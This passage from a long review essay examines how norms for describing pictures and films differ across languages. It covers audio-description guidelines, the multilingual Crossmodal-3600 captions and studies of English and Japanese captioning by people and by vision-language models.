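Other rules conflict within Europe or within China. The German guidelines generally have describers withhold a character's name until the film mentions it, whereas the British ones let them give it as early as possible unless the plot depends on keeping it secret. The Shanghai guidelines are closer to the German ones, and suggest phrases such as "a middle-aged woman" until the character is named. Describers in Guangzhou may use film terms such as "close-up" and "flashback" where appropriate, but those in Shanghai should use them only when essential. The Beijing guidelines call for formal language, and the Shanghai ones for everyday language.

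A few rules would make little sense in another language. "He" and "she" sound the same in Mandarin, so Shanghai describers should not use both in one sentence for different people. A common standard could leave such rules to each language without any disagreement about what makes a good description.

Similarities between guidelines should be interpreted with the same caution. *A Comparative Study of Audio Description Guidelines Prevalent in Different Countries* (Greening, Petré and Rai, 2010), written for Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People, found only minor differences among the guidelines of Spain, Germany, France, Britain, Greece and the United States. But the German guidelines of 1997 served as a blueprint for many later ones, according to Tor-Carroggio and Vercauteren, and authors often borrow from foreign documents. The six sets of guidelines may therefore reflect far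 fewer than six independent judgements.

Guidelines have one clear advantage over captions and retellings as evidence, in that their authors state openly what they think a good description should contain. But they have few authors, and most of the early European ones were practitioners who drew on their own experience and often neglected feedback from users. The Shanghai organisation has a blind leader and invites users to screenings to comment on its descriptions. In Hong Kong, Dawning Leung proposed guidelines based on experimental research, but they remain little known in mainland China.

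### From rules to strategies

European researchers eventually produced common guidelines through the ADLAB project, which aimed to pool the experience of different countries and work towards "a more standardised set of criteria" (*From source text to target text*). The 2015 guidelines standardise how describers make decisions more than the wording they choose. A describer first uses ideas from narratology, the study of how stories work, to identify what the audience needs in order to follow the story. The describer then chooses a strategy to suit the genre, the scene and the listeners. Mazur, in *The ADLAB Project and Functionalism in Translation*, also proposes guidelines in the form of strategies.

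This approach can accommodate national differences because it leaves most of them to the describer. It therefore includes no general rule for whether "she is amazed" is better than "her eyes open wide". Someone comparing the two would need to know the film and the audience.

Researchers are still working on the other original aim, translating scripts. *Using Annotated Pivot Templates to Transfer Culture Specific References in Audio Description* (2024) reports a study in which five audiovisual translators and one describer translated descriptions of five Spanish clips into Polish from an English template. The template included annotations to help with cultural references that a translator might miss from the English wording alone.

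## What speakers of 31 languages mention in the same photographs

The Pear Tree Project compared how 11 groups of students described a single film. To learn what people tend to mention in pictures more generally, researchers need speakers of each language to describe the same large set of pictures. Google Research released such a dataset, Crossmodal-3600, in 2022. It contains 261,375 captions of 3,600 photographs in 36 languages, or about two per photograph in each language. Google built it to test captioning systems outside English, but researchers can also use it to compare how speakers of different languages describe the same photographs.

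### How Google chose the photographs and the writers

For *Crossmodal-3600*, Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2022) chose 30 languages roughly by their share of web content, then added English and five languages with less data: Bengali, Cusco Quechua, Maori, Swahili and Telugu. The photographs came from Open Images, a public collection, and all had GPS coordinates. An algorithm picked 100 for each language from places where people speak it, starting with the languages that had the fewest candidate photographs, such as Persian. If an area had too few, it searched the rest of the country, then the continent, and finally the world.

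This worked for most languages. Persian needed 14 photographs from elsewhere on the continent. Hindi got none from its own region, because the algorithm had already assigned those to Bengali and Telugu.

The writers were paid professionals. They were native speakers where possible and fluent speakers otherwise, and all had to read English well because the instructions were in English.

Published accounts disagree about how many people wrote the captions. Berger and Ponti write that Google employed only two annotators per language. Thapliyal and colleagues write that two annotators worked independently on each image, which would allow a larger team to share the 3,600 photographs. "Two" most likely means two per image, because Thapliyal and colleagues also refer to a "pool" of annotators for each language, and three people rated each caption in the quality checks. Some photographs also have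 three or more captions in one language, including 1,360 photographs in German and 829 in Dutch. But Thapliyal and colleagues give no total for any language, so the number of annotators could still be small enough for one person's habits to look like a national trait.

### One style for 36 languages

Google's team wanted captions in the same style in every language, but not translations, which tend to keep the word order and word choices of the original. So they showed writers the style in English and then had them write captions in their own language.

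In each session, the writer first saw 15 photographs with English captions from a captioning model and rated each caption from excellent to bad. The writer then saw the photographs again one at a time, without the captions, and described each one in the target language. The team expected people to forget the exact wording of 15 captions but absorb their style. Google's announcement of the dataset, also titled *Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal and Pont-Tuset, 2022), gives the template behind the English captions: the main objects, what they are doing, and the environment, often with an attribute such as a "smiling" person or a "red" car.

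Writers also had written instructions to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired friend and to cover all the main objects, activities and relationships. "Young boy" was better than "young child", which was better than "person". Writers were to identify the main object or person, then the main relation, activity, attributes and background, and combine these into a caption such as "a smiling girl standing in a classroom". Before the main job, the team ran pilots on 150 photographs, clarifying the guidelines and repeating the pilot until few captions were poor. The first six languages needed four or five pilots each.

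These instructions specify who the reader is, what to include and how specific to be, which is much of what a description norm would cover. A Thai writer who thought a good description should begin with the setting, or leave out people's ages, would have had good reason to set that preference aside. The model that supplied the examples was trained on English captions in the style of Microsoft's COCO Captions, so rules for English-speaking crowd workers indirectly shaped captions in 36 languages. Choosing only people who read English well may have narrowed the differences further. The dataset therefore probably understates how much norms vary. To measure by how much, Google would need a second set of captions from people who had seen no English examples.

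Fixing the style also meant that the instructions were the same for every language. In most comparisons of existing captions, the instructions differed, which may be why the captions differ between languages.

The captions still varied a good deal. One photograph shows a silver Porsche racing car in a museum, with other cars behind it. A Czech writer wrote only "historic racing cars" (in translation). One German writer mentioned racing cars of different colours at a car show, while another gave the model number, the low platform and the name of the museum in Stuttgart. A Romanian writer thought the cars were toys on a shelf. The two German captions differ more from each other than many pairs of captions in different languages do.

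The team also had people rate 600 captions in each language. The share rated good or excellent ranged from 70% in Swahili to 100% in Bengali. Each language had its own raters, so the Swahili raters may simply have been stricter. All the raters applied Google's definition of an excellent caption, which may have differed from their own preferences.

One result in the paper could suggest that differences between languages hardly matter. The team had people compare captions from pairs of models, then checked whether CIDEr, an automatic score of how closely a machine's caption matches human captions of the same image, favoured the same model. CIDEr agreed well with people's choices when it used captions written by speakers of the language (a correlation of 0.88). But it did about as well with captions machine-translated from English, and similar tests with German, Greek, Hebrew, Hungarian and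 Swahili captions sometimes gave slightly better results. If speakers of each language wanted different content, their own captions should have predicted their choices better.

This is a weak test of whether norms differ, though. All four models had learned from English captions and machine translations of them, so raters never had to choose between, say, an English and a Japanese way of describing a scene. The models also differed in overall quality, and people can agree on which caption is more accurate even if they disagree about what an accurate caption should contain. Thapliyal and colleagues suggest that the result arose because their guidelines put informativeness above fluency, and CIDEr is not very sensitive to fluency either.

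### Counting what people mention

In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, Berger and Ponti (2025) used these captions to compare what people mention when they describe the same photograph. They translated the captions into English with Google's translation service, because software for finding and classifying nouns exists for only a few languages. They left out Bengali, Maori, Quechua, Swahili and Telugu, for which native speakers rate the service poorly. Of the remaining 31 languages, 19 are European and none originated in sub-Saharan Africa.

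They then matched the nouns to WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a tree from general to specific. When a noun had several meanings, they used the language model BERT to choose the one that best fitted the sentence. They chose 25 broad categories, such as animals, clothing and sky. Each had to appear at least 100 times in the captions and be something a viewer can see is present or absent, which ruled out "city". Including the more specific categories under them, such as "squirrel" under "animal", there were 649 categories in total.

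Captions sometimes mention things that are not in the picture. For example, "A woman standing with her back to the camera" mentions a camera that the photograph doesn't show. Berger and Ponti therefore recorded by hand which of the 25 broad categories appeared in each of the 3,600 photographs, and discarded mentions of anything else.

To check the program, the researchers went through 155 captions by hand, five per language, and found 247 mentions. The program also reported 247, of which 240 were right, so precision and recall were both 0.97. The program works well overall, but five captions per language are too few to show whether it works equally well for every language.

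The measure they calculated is saliency, the share of captions that mention a given kind of thing. For a language l, a kind of thing o and an image i, it is

saliency(l, o, i) = (captions of i in l that mention o) / (all captions of i in l)

Their example is a photograph of Balinese dancers. Both Indonesian captions mention dancers, so the saliency of "dancer" in Indonesian is 2/2, or 1. A dancer is a person, so the saliency of "person" is also 1. Of the three Dutch captions, one mentions dancers, another mentions two people in costume, and the third mentions only an Asian traditional costume during a performance. The saliency in Dutch is therefore 1/3 for "dancer" and 2/3 for "person".

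The measure resembles one in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), which estimated how likely someone is to use an English word when the thing it refers to is in the picture. The probability was high for "elephant" and low for "bright", partly because people have no other everyday word for an elephant. Using WordNet makes the measure less dependent on word choice, since "dancer", "woman" and "people" all count as mentions of a person.

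With two captions per photograph, a category's saliency in one photograph can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so Berger and Ponti averaged it over all the photographs in which the category was visible.

### Animals, people and the sky

Averaged across languages, animals (0.69), food (0.67) and people (0.66) had the highest saliency, while bags (0.11), watches and clocks (0.09) and jewellery (0.07) had the lowest. Speakers of all 31 languages largely shared this ranking, at least at the top and bottom.

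The languages differed most in how often their speakers mentioned the sky. The standard deviation across languages was 0.109 for sky, compared with 0.069 for plants and 0.063 for mountains. All three are often in the background, and Berger and Ponti see a link with the earlier experiments in which Japanese and American people gave different amounts of attention to context.

Google's instructions may partly explain why captions in different languages agree about people and animals but differ over the sky. Every writer had to start from the main object or person, and raters had to mark down captions that missed an important one. Writers also had to identify the background, but they could do this with either "in a field" or "under a blue sky", so mentioning the sky was optional.

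The spread between languages also includes differences between individual writers. Berger and Ponti do not report how much writers of the same language differed, which would be the natural comparison.

Some of the variation follows geography and language family, which individual quirks would not be expected to do. Berger and Ponti calculated how much each pair of languages differed in saliency, then compared this with other kinds of distance between them.

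| Distance between languages | Correlation with difference in saliency | p |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Genetic (how closely the languages are related) | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Featural (how much their sets of speech sounds overlap) | −0.01 | 0.92 |

Speakers of neighbouring or related languages are thus only slightly more likely to mention similar things. Geographic distance, with a correlation of 0.34, accounts for about 12% of the variation in saliency distance, and genetic distance accounts for about 7%. The two overlap, since related languages are often spoken near each other. Translation software could also contribute to the correlations if it handles related languages in similar ways.

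The lack of correlation with featural distance does not help settle whether grammar shapes descriptions, as the linguists Tajima and Duffield argued it does in Japanese. Featural distance compares speech sounds, and there is little reason to expect speakers of languages with similar consonants to mention similar objects. A measure of word order would be a better test.

The weak correlations suggest that grouping a reward model's raters by region or language family would capture only a small part of the variation in what people mention. The remaining variation may still matter, because it could include real differences between neighbouring communities as well as noise.

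### An armchair, a chair or a piece of furniture

A person describing an armchair can call it furniture, a chair or an armchair. In 1976 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues proposed that people prefer a middle level of detail, which they called the basic level. On this theory most people would say "chair".

Berger and Ponti measured how deep in the WordNet hierarchy each mention lay. In all 31 languages, most mentions were at depths 5 to 10, and few were very general or very specific. Berger and Ponti conclude that speakers of every language prefer the middle of the hierarchy.

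The result fits Rosch's theory but is not a strong test of it. If most everyday nouns lie in the middle of the WordNet tree, captions would cluster there even if writers had no preference for a level. Depth is also not a consistent measure of specificity across branches. WordNet has six steps from "animal" to "squirrel", including "chordate" and "placental", which hardly anyone would use in a caption. The tree was designed for English, so translation may replace a word for a category that English lacks with a more general one. Google had also told the writers how specific to be.

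Experts also tend to use more specific names in their own field. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) found that two open models, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D, usually use basic-level names and also show this shift for experts. They think the models learned both tendencies from human data. If so, the name a model normally uses for something will depend on whose captions it was trained on.

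### Photographs from Japan

Researchers can also use the dataset to separate the effect of a scene from the effect of the person describing it. Berger and Ponti counted how many things people mentioned in photographs from Japan and from English-speaking places. Speakers of all 31 languages, including Japanese and English, mentioned more in the Japanese photographs. This supports Miyamoto, Nisbett and Masuda's finding that Japanese street scenes contain more elements than American ones.

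The agreement among 31 languages is less conclusive than it sounds, because all of them describe the same 100 Japanese photographs. If these are unusually busy, every language would show the effect. A sample of 100 can be narrow; Berger and Ponti found that 17 of the 100 photographs from Ukrainian-speaking areas show the same protest. GPS coordinates also don't identify the photographer, and Thapliyal and colleagues noticed that several photographers had names that seemed foreign to the place. Tourists may prefer busier scenes than residents do.

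Familiarity seems to matter less than what is in the scene. Speakers of most languages mentioned about as many things in photographs from home as in photographs from abroad, and those who mentioned more in one set usually mentioned more in the other (a correlation of 0.64). The main exceptions were speakers of Filipino, Vietnamese, Japanese and Thai, who mentioned more in photographs from home. The photographs from Japan must explain at least part of the difference for Japanese, since everyone else also mentioned more in them. The same could be true of the other three languages.

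### English and Japanese captions from thousands of writers

Because Crossmodal-3600 may have few writers per language, Berger and Ponti used larger datasets to compare English and Japanese. Microsoft's COCO Captions has about five English captions for each of some 120,000 photographs. *STAIR Captions* (Yoshikawa, Shigeto and Takeuchi, 2017) added five Japanese captions for each photograph, written by about 2,100 people who did not see the English ones.

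| More salient in English | Ratio | More salient in Japanese | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing implements | 2.06 | Clothing | 2.09 |
| Kitchen utensils | 1.43 | Body parts | 1.51 |
| Buildings | 1.42 | Mountains | 1.42 |
| Furniture | 1.39 | Musical instruments | 1.32 |
| Bodies of water | 1.27 | Bags | 1.18 |

All the differences except the one for musical instruments were statistically significant. Clothing has low saliency in general, so a modest difference in percentage points can produce a large ratio. A ratio of 2.09 therefore does not mean that most Japanese captions mention clothes.

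English speakers mentioned buildings, furniture and water more often than Japanese speakers did, although these often form the setting of a photograph. Japanese speakers more often mentioned clothes and body parts, which belong to the people in the picture and so count as foreground, as a fish's colour did in the underwater experiments. Those experiments would have suggested a different pattern, and only the result for mountains clearly fits it. The comparison is rough, because a building can also be the main subject and nobody sorted these mentions into foreground and background. But it is a reason not to assume that Japanese speakers always devote more of a description to the setting.

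Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025) compared the same two datasets word by word in *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*. In one example, an English caption describes a person riding a snowboard down a hill, and the Japanese one describes a person "wearing blue clothing" who is snowboarding. "Furniture" appeared 4.2 times as often in the English captions, while Japanese writers named sofas slightly more often. "Sunglasses" appeared 5.6 times as often in the Japanese captions. Buettner and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may mention sunglasses because they are less common there.

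Some of these gaps reflect how people name things rather than what they mention. "Bread" appeared 2.8 times as often in Japanese partly because writers used phrases such as "bread with meat" for a sandwich. Buettner and colleagues warn that translation and the odd structure of WordNet may account for other gaps.

The instructions also differed. Chen and colleagues told the English-speaking workers to write at least eight words, describe all the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. Yoshikawa and colleagues asked for one sentence of more than 15 characters about what the picture shows, without emotions or opinions.

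The English rule against unimportant details, which the Japanese workers didn't have, could explain some of the gap in clothing, since a worker who took it seriously might leave out a shirt. But pens and kitchen utensils are usually minor details too, and English speakers mentioned those more. Length alone can't explain the results either. If Japanese captions just contained more, most categories should have been more salient in Japanese, but at least five were significantly more salient in English. The rules could still have had subtler effects. Writers who need a few more words to reach the minimum may add different things, and the one-sentence limit may have left Japanese writers less room for buildings and furniture.

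Crossmodal-3600 gave its English and Japanese writers identical instructions, so different rules cannot have caused the differences between their captions. Berger and Ponti found an even larger gap there, with clothing 3.78 times as salient in Japanese as in English and body parts 3.52 times. A few unusual writers could have caused that gap, but they would not explain the same tendency among the 2,100 people who wrote the STAIR captions. Together, the two comparisons make it likely that Japanese writers mention clothing more often, though neither gives a reliable figure for how much more.

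The evidence is weaker for particular garments. When Berger and Ponti tested each garment separately, only shirts were significantly more salient in Japanese in both datasets. In addition, their method counts only nouns, so "a man in a red shirt" counts as mentioning clothing but "a man in red" does not. If English speakers use phrases like "a man in red" more often than Japanese speakers do, part of the gap comes from how they word the same detail.

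## How much detail each language gives, and what models learn from it

Berger and Ponti counted nouns. Noun counts can show that Japanese captions mention clothing more often than English ones, but not how much detail they give about the clothes. Word counts don't measure detail across languages either, because some languages express more in each word. Thapliyal and colleagues report that captions in Crossmodal-3600 average 5.0 words in Cusco Quechua, 9.4 in English and 18.0 in Vietnamese.

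In *Computer Vision Datasets and Models Exhibit Cultural and Linguistic Diversity in Perception*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) compared the content of captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They had GPT-4 translate the captions into English, then used a language model to turn each one into a scene graph, which lists the objects in a caption, their attributes and the relations between them. "A yellow boat on a river" contains two objects, one attribute and one relation. When they combined several captions of one photograph, they counted each object once, even if one writer called it a "person" and another a "man".

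They did this for the human captions in Crossmodal-3600 and for captions that Google's Vertex service and the open model LLaVA generated for the same photographs.

| Average content of a set of human captions of one photograph | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.59 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| Korean | 2.71 | 1.59 | 1.46 |
| Chinese | 2.99 | 1.71 | 2.01 |
| Russian | 3.03 | 1.88 | 1.74 |
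| Japanese | 3.41 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Average of all seven languages | 2.98 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| English, French and Chinese combined | 3.71 | 2.41 | 2.36 |
| Average of three-language sets | 4.35 | 2.94 | 2.97 |

The Japanese captions mentioned 32% more objects than the English ones and nearly twice as many attributes. The French and German captions fell in between. The attribute result fits poorly with the holistic and analytic account, in which Westerners concentrate more on an object and its attributes. It doesn't contradict the account outright, because the counts also include attributes of things in the background.

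Translation probably didn't cause much of the difference. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations 4.68 out of 5 on average, and the Japanese ones 4.48.

However, a small experiment by Ye and colleagues gave a different result. They recruited ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan to describe 30 photographs. Together, the ten English captions of a photograph mentioned 9.13 objects on average, and the ten Japanese captions mentioned 8.97. The Japanese speakers did seem to mention the background more. In the published examples, the Japanese speakers described a man sitting among suitcases where the English speakers mentioned only the luggage, but the researchers chose these examples. Crossmodal-3600 may have had few writers per language, so without support from a second group, its evidence that Japanese speakers generally give more detail is weak.

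### How much mixing languages adds

Ye and colleagues mainly asked whether captions in several languages cover more of a picture than the same number of captions in one language. The averages in the table suggest they do, with 46% more objects in the three-language sets (4.35 against 2.98). The first version of the work, *Cultural and Linguistic Diversity Improves Visual Representations* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023), gives a lower figure for the same effect, 21.8%, based on machine captions. A later summary gives 29.9%, about the average increase across the human, Vertex and LLaVA captions.

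The 46% is an average over many combinations of languages. Adding French and Chinese to English raises the object count by 43%, from 2.59 to 3.71. The gain also depends heavily on which language you start from. The English captions mention the fewest objects, and the average three-language set mentions only 28% more objects than the Japanese captions.

The number of captions is a more serious problem. Ye and colleagues label every set as containing three, but Thapliyal and colleagues' statistics show that each photograph in Crossmodal-3600 has exactly two English captions, and that none has three in Russian or Japanese. The comparison between one language and three is therefore probably unfair, though the comparison between English and Japanese is still fair because both have two captions for almost every photograph.

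A second test points to the same problem. Ye and colleagues used a language model to represent captions as points, with similar texts close together, and measured the largest distance between any two captions in each set. In the first version, they noted the shortage of captions and used only two in each mixed set. The distance was 0.38 for English alone and 0.46 for English with Chinese. In the later version, the English distance is still 0.38, but the mixed set contains English, French and Chinese and reaches 0.54. The unchanged English figure suggests that the English sets still had two captions while the mixed sets had three. Adding a third caption can't reduce the largest distance or the number of objects, so some of the 46% probably comes from the extra caption.

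The gains were smaller when the sets were equal in size. Three-language sets had 20% more objects than single-language sets for Vertex and 24% more for LLaVA. In the small experiment, five English and five Japanese captions together mentioned 9.90 objects, about 8% more than ten English captions. That comparison may understate the effect for smaller sets, because ten captions in any language cover most of what people are likely to mention.

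Most of the extra objects in the machine captions seem to be real. Ye and colleagues repeated the count with photographs from Visual Genome, a dataset in which annotators listed each picture's contents in detail, and counted only objects on those lists. Vertex's captions in English, French and Chinese still covered 23.9% more objects than three of its English captions.

One model captioning in three languages covered 92.4% as many objects as three different models captioning in English. A developer who wants broader coverage could therefore gain at least as much by using several models as by using several languages.

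### What two languages have in common

Ye and colleagues report that captions in any two of the languages share an average of 63.1% of their objects and 39.5% of their relations. These percentages come from Vertex's captions, so they don't measure how differently people describe pictures. The supplement to the 2025 version, *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, lists the overlaps next to totals that match those for Vertex's captions, not the human ones.

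Vertex is a poor guide to how many objects people mention in each language. Its Japanese captions mention fewer objects than its captions in any of the other six languages (3.13, against 3.65 in English), whereas among captions written by people, the Japanese ones mention the most. Interpreting the 63.1% also requires knowing what percentage of objects two sets of captions in the same language share. If that were 70%, language would make little difference to what the captions mention.

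Broad coverage is useful in training data because a model can learn from one caption what another leaves out. But coverage is not a good standard for judging a single description. A description that included everything English, French and Chinese writers mention would be longer than any of them chose to write, so a reward model that scored it highest would not match the habits of any of the three groups.

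### Training a model on one language's captions

To find out whether models pick up these differences, Ye and colleagues trained seven copies of GIT, an image captioning model, each on captions from a different language for the same 1,800 photographs. An eighth copy learned from a mixture of all seven. The captions were all in English translation, so the copies could learn different content and phrasing but not different languages. Each copy then described another 1,800 photographs. The researchers compared its captions with those from each language using SPICE, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the objects, attributes and relations match.

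In every language, the copy trained on that language scored highest. On Japanese captions, for example, it scored 0.27, while the copy trained on English scored 0.23. These scores are also for Vertex's captions, so they show one model learning another model's captioning patterns.

The 2025 supplement gives scores for human captions, which are lower but mostly follow the same pattern. The Japanese-trained copy scored 0.154 on Japanese captions and the English-trained one 0.129. Chinese was the exception, because the copies trained on French, Russian and the mixture all outscored the Chinese-trained one. The supplement's table for LLaVA's captions repeats Vertex's scores, apparently by mistake, so it adds no evidence.

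The copy trained on the mixture is the closest to a single model for everyone. On human captions, it came first or second in five of the seven languages. It lost most in English, where it scored 0.179, compared with 0.254 for the English-trained copy. Only a seventh of its training captions came from English, so a larger mixture might have reduced the loss.

The copies may have learned patterns that aren't cultural. The same pool of annotators wrote the training and test captions for each language, so a copy could score well by learning the habits of a few people. Translation could also have left traces that the copies learned to reproduce. Ye and colleagues tested for such traces by training a simple classifier to guess a caption's original language from a numerical representation of its English text. It was right 16.4% of the time, barely above the 14.3% expected by chance. This suggests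 that translation left few traces, but also that differences in content are small in any one caption, since the classifier could have used those too.

### Word order in Japanese and English model captions

Sabir, Azinovič and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the Japanese habit of starting with the setting in model captions. They had models caption 5,000 COCO photographs, then used GPT-4o to classify each caption as "holistic" if it began with the background and "analytic" if it began with an object. This definition of holistic is narrow, because a caption that starts with a motorcycle and then describes the beach in detail counts as analytic.

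GPT-4o's own captions were holistic 19.8% of the time in English and 28.6% in Japanese. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, wrote holistic captions 13.5% of the time in English and 21.1% in Japanese. But Gemma's higher share in Japanese depended on the examples given to the judge. With five random examples instead of six balanced ones, 14.5% of its English captions and 13.5% of its Japanese captions counted as holistic.

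VILA-JP, a model built for Japanese, reached 16.9%, less than GPT-4o reached in English. Sabir and colleagues suggest that the models keep an English bias even when they write in Japanese. *See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) also reports a Western bias in how vision-language models understand images.

Sabir and colleagues then translated human captions to see how much of the difference came from the language itself.

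| Human captions classified as holistic | In English | In Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English COCO captions | 12.3% (original) | 27.5% (translated) |
| Japanese captions of COCO photographs | 16.3% (translated) | 27.5% (original) |

Translating the English captions into Japanese more than doubled the share classified as holistic, bringing it level with that of the Japanese captions, although the writers and content were the same. When the researchers translated the English captions back into English, the share fell to 15.2%, about one percentage point below that of the Japanese captions translated into English. Word order can therefore explain almost all of the difference between the two sets. Sabir and colleagues describe the Japanese captions as professional translations of the English ones. If so, the comparison did not include Japanese speakers' own choices about what to mention.

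GPT-4o's Japanese and English captions differ by about nine points, which is less than the 15-point shift from translation alone, so the difference isn't evidence that the model has learned a Japanese way of seeing. The gap is consistent with Tajima and Duffield's argument that Japanese speakers often mention the setting first because the grammar requires it. A reward model that learned to prefer Japanese captions beginning with the background might only be learning to prefer natural Japanese.

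The choice of photographs made a larger difference than the language. Among 1,000 photographs taken in Japan, 57.6% of GPT-4o's English captions and 73.4% of its Japanese captions were holistic. Sabir and colleagues attribute the increase to the cultural context of the images, but they selected the two sets differently. They kept COCO photographs only if software could confidently identify an object, and hand-picked the Japanese photographs to balance scenes dominated by objects with scenes dominated by background. More captions would begin with the background in the hand-picked set even if all the photographs came from one country.

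GPT-4o was also an unreliable judge. Three native Japanese speakers checked captions of 200 COCO photographs and classified 17.8% of GPT-4o's Japanese captions as holistic, whereas GPT-4o classified 29.0% that way. These tests used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The effect of translation on human captions depends on the judge, but not on which model wrote the descriptions.

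### Rewriting English captions before translating them

Developers who have few captions in a language often train on translations from English, which keep the English writers' choices of what to mention. Buettner and colleagues tried changing the content of English captions before translating them. They gave Llama 3.2 a photograph and its English caption, plus two captions of a similar photograph, one by an English speaker and one by a Japanese speaker. Llama used the pair as an example for rewriting the first caption. When the Japanese speaker in the example had mentioned a snowboarder's blue clothing, Llama added a red hat to a caption about a skier. The researchers then translated the rewritten captions into Japanese and added them to the training data. They did the same for German.

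They used the data to train mCLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. It is closer to a reward model than a captioning model is, though it scores the match and not the quality of the description. In the test, mCLIP had to find the right photograph for a native speaker's caption and the right caption for a photograph. The results are averages of how often the correct match was in its top one, top five and top ten choices.

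| Captions used to train mCLIP | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| With paraphrases added | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| With rewrites based on the photograph | 40.4 | 38.2 |
| With rewrites also guided by native captions | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| Native captions only | 44.7 | 38.8 |

In German, the guided rewrites did as well as native captions. In Japanese they closed less than half of the gap, and adding all three kinds of rewrite raised the score only to 42.0. The comparison slightly favours the rewrites, because they were added to the translated captions and gave the model more text to learn from.

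More of the improvement came from variety than from Japanese or German habits. Rewriting without native examples raised the Japanese score by 1.9 points, and adding the examples raised it by a further 0.8. In German, the figures were 0.8 and 0.6. The remaining gap in Japanese is not all cultural, since native captions also avoid translation errors.

Buettner and colleagues looked separately at cases where a model trained on native captions succeeded and one trained on translations failed. The Japanese-guided rewrites scored 15.1 on these cases, compared with 11.9 for unguided rewrites and 58.9 for native captions. The native score is high partly because the researchers selected cases where that model had succeeded, but guiding the rewrites with examples still made more difference on these cases than on the full test.

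The Japanese examples did not help with other languages. When Buettner and colleagues tested the models on Crossmodal-3600, the guided rewrites were best for Japanese, but unguided rewrites were better for Chinese (54.8 against 54.4) and Czech (45.6 against 44.2). The difference for Chinese is small, but if Japanese and Chinese speakers shared an East Asian style, the Japanese examples should have helped with Chinese too. Like Tajima and Duffield's experiments, this is a reason not to pool Japanese and Chinese captions as if they followed one norm.

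### Longer captions from speech

Most captions in these datasets are one sentence long, so writers have to leave things out. *DenseAnnotate* (Lin, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2025) collected much longer ones by having people talk about a picture for one to three minutes. Software transcribed the recordings, and GPT-4o combined several people's transcripts into a final caption. The image collection has 8,746 captions in 20 languages. In its larger part, the median English caption is 820 characters long, compared with an average of 52 in COCO.

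Median lengths in that part range from 72 words in Urdu to 169 in Hindi, with 157 in English and 104 in Korean. These numbers don't measure how much detail speakers of each language prefer, because everyone had to talk for at least a minute and answer set questions about the objects, their positions, any text and the background. Only ten captions are in Urdu. In the other part of the collection, which had somewhat different questions, the median was 134 words in Spanish, compared with 97 in this part, and 77 in Korean, compared with 104. The participants were also students at the researchers' university, so they may not describe pictures as people in their home countries would.

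Fixed questions do have an advantage for studying what people know. Everyone has to address the background, so someone who says little about it may not have recognised what was there. One photograph shows people in red robes carrying signs in a procession. The English caption mentions "cryptic inscriptions", while the Chinese caption gives the words on two of the signs and identifies the scene as a traditional Chinese activity.

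Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 on the long captions and tested it on Crossmodal-3600, measuring how closely its wording matched that of the human captions. Scores rose in most languages but fell in eight, including German and Spanish, for which the training set had only 21 and 51 captions. The largest gains were in Russian and Chinese, where the original model had scored close to zero. Scores that low suggest that it often failed to produce a usable caption in those languages, so the gains are weak evidence about whether it learned how much detail speakers want.

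Lin and colleagues also trained another model, Qwen2-VL, on 600 Chinese captions and had three native Chinese speakers compare its descriptions of 31 photographs with those of the original model. The judges more often favoured the trained model for recognising cultural elements, explaining them and describing them richly. All three criteria reward cultural detail, so a judge who preferred a shorter description had no way to record that preference.

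## Naming people and places, and the question of politeness

A writer who mentions a woman in a photograph has to decide what to call her. "Woman", "Asian woman", "middle-aged woman" and "grandmother" could all refer to the same person. Similarly, a writer can name a famous garden or just mention a pond. When people in different countries choose differently, it may be because they disagree about what a caption should contain, take different things for granted, or know different things.

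Many of the clearest examples come from van Miltenburg and colleagues, who compared Dutch, German and English captions of 1,014 photographs from Flickr30K, a dataset of Flickr photographs. Each photograph has five captions per language. The English and German captions already existed, and the researchers used the same task design to collect the Dutch ones. Workers saw photographs in batches of five and described each "in one complete, but simple sentence" for five US cents. Different instructions are therefore less likely to explain differences between the languages here than in the comparison of English and Japanese COCO captions.

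### Guesses about strangers

In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) found many captions that go beyond what the photograph shows. The researchers who built an earlier part of the dataset had believed that annotators who knew nothing about a photograph would describe only what was visible. One photograph shows a blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, looking at each other indoors. One annotator wrote roughly that, but another wrote that a boss was scolding a worker, and a third that a manager was talking to an employee about job performance. Other annotators called dark-skinned people African-American whether or not the photograph came from the United States, and took a man in a workshop for a graphic designer.

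Dutch and German workers guess too. Workers in all three languages suggested that an older woman in one photograph was a grandmother. One German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians, but a single caption is weak evidence about German speakers. Guesses about families look more like a shared habit, but van Miltenburg and colleagues did not count these guesses, so they may be more common in one language than another.

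Some of these workers may have thought that a good description explains the scene, and others may not have noticed that they were guessing. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent such guessing in COCO by telling workers not to describe what might have happened in the past or might happen in the future, or what a person might say.

Workers also sometimes mention what is missing from a picture. An English-speaking worker wrote that a boy was eating pie "without utensils", which suggests that the worker expected him to use some. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found 27 such negations in English, 20 in German and 11 in Dutch, and concluded that the rates are about the same. All three rates are low, but if the true rates were equal, counts this far apart would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the evidence for a common rate is weak. Only one photograph drew a negation in all three languages.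 Workers described the man in it, who has two prosthetic legs, as having no legs.

### What goes without saying

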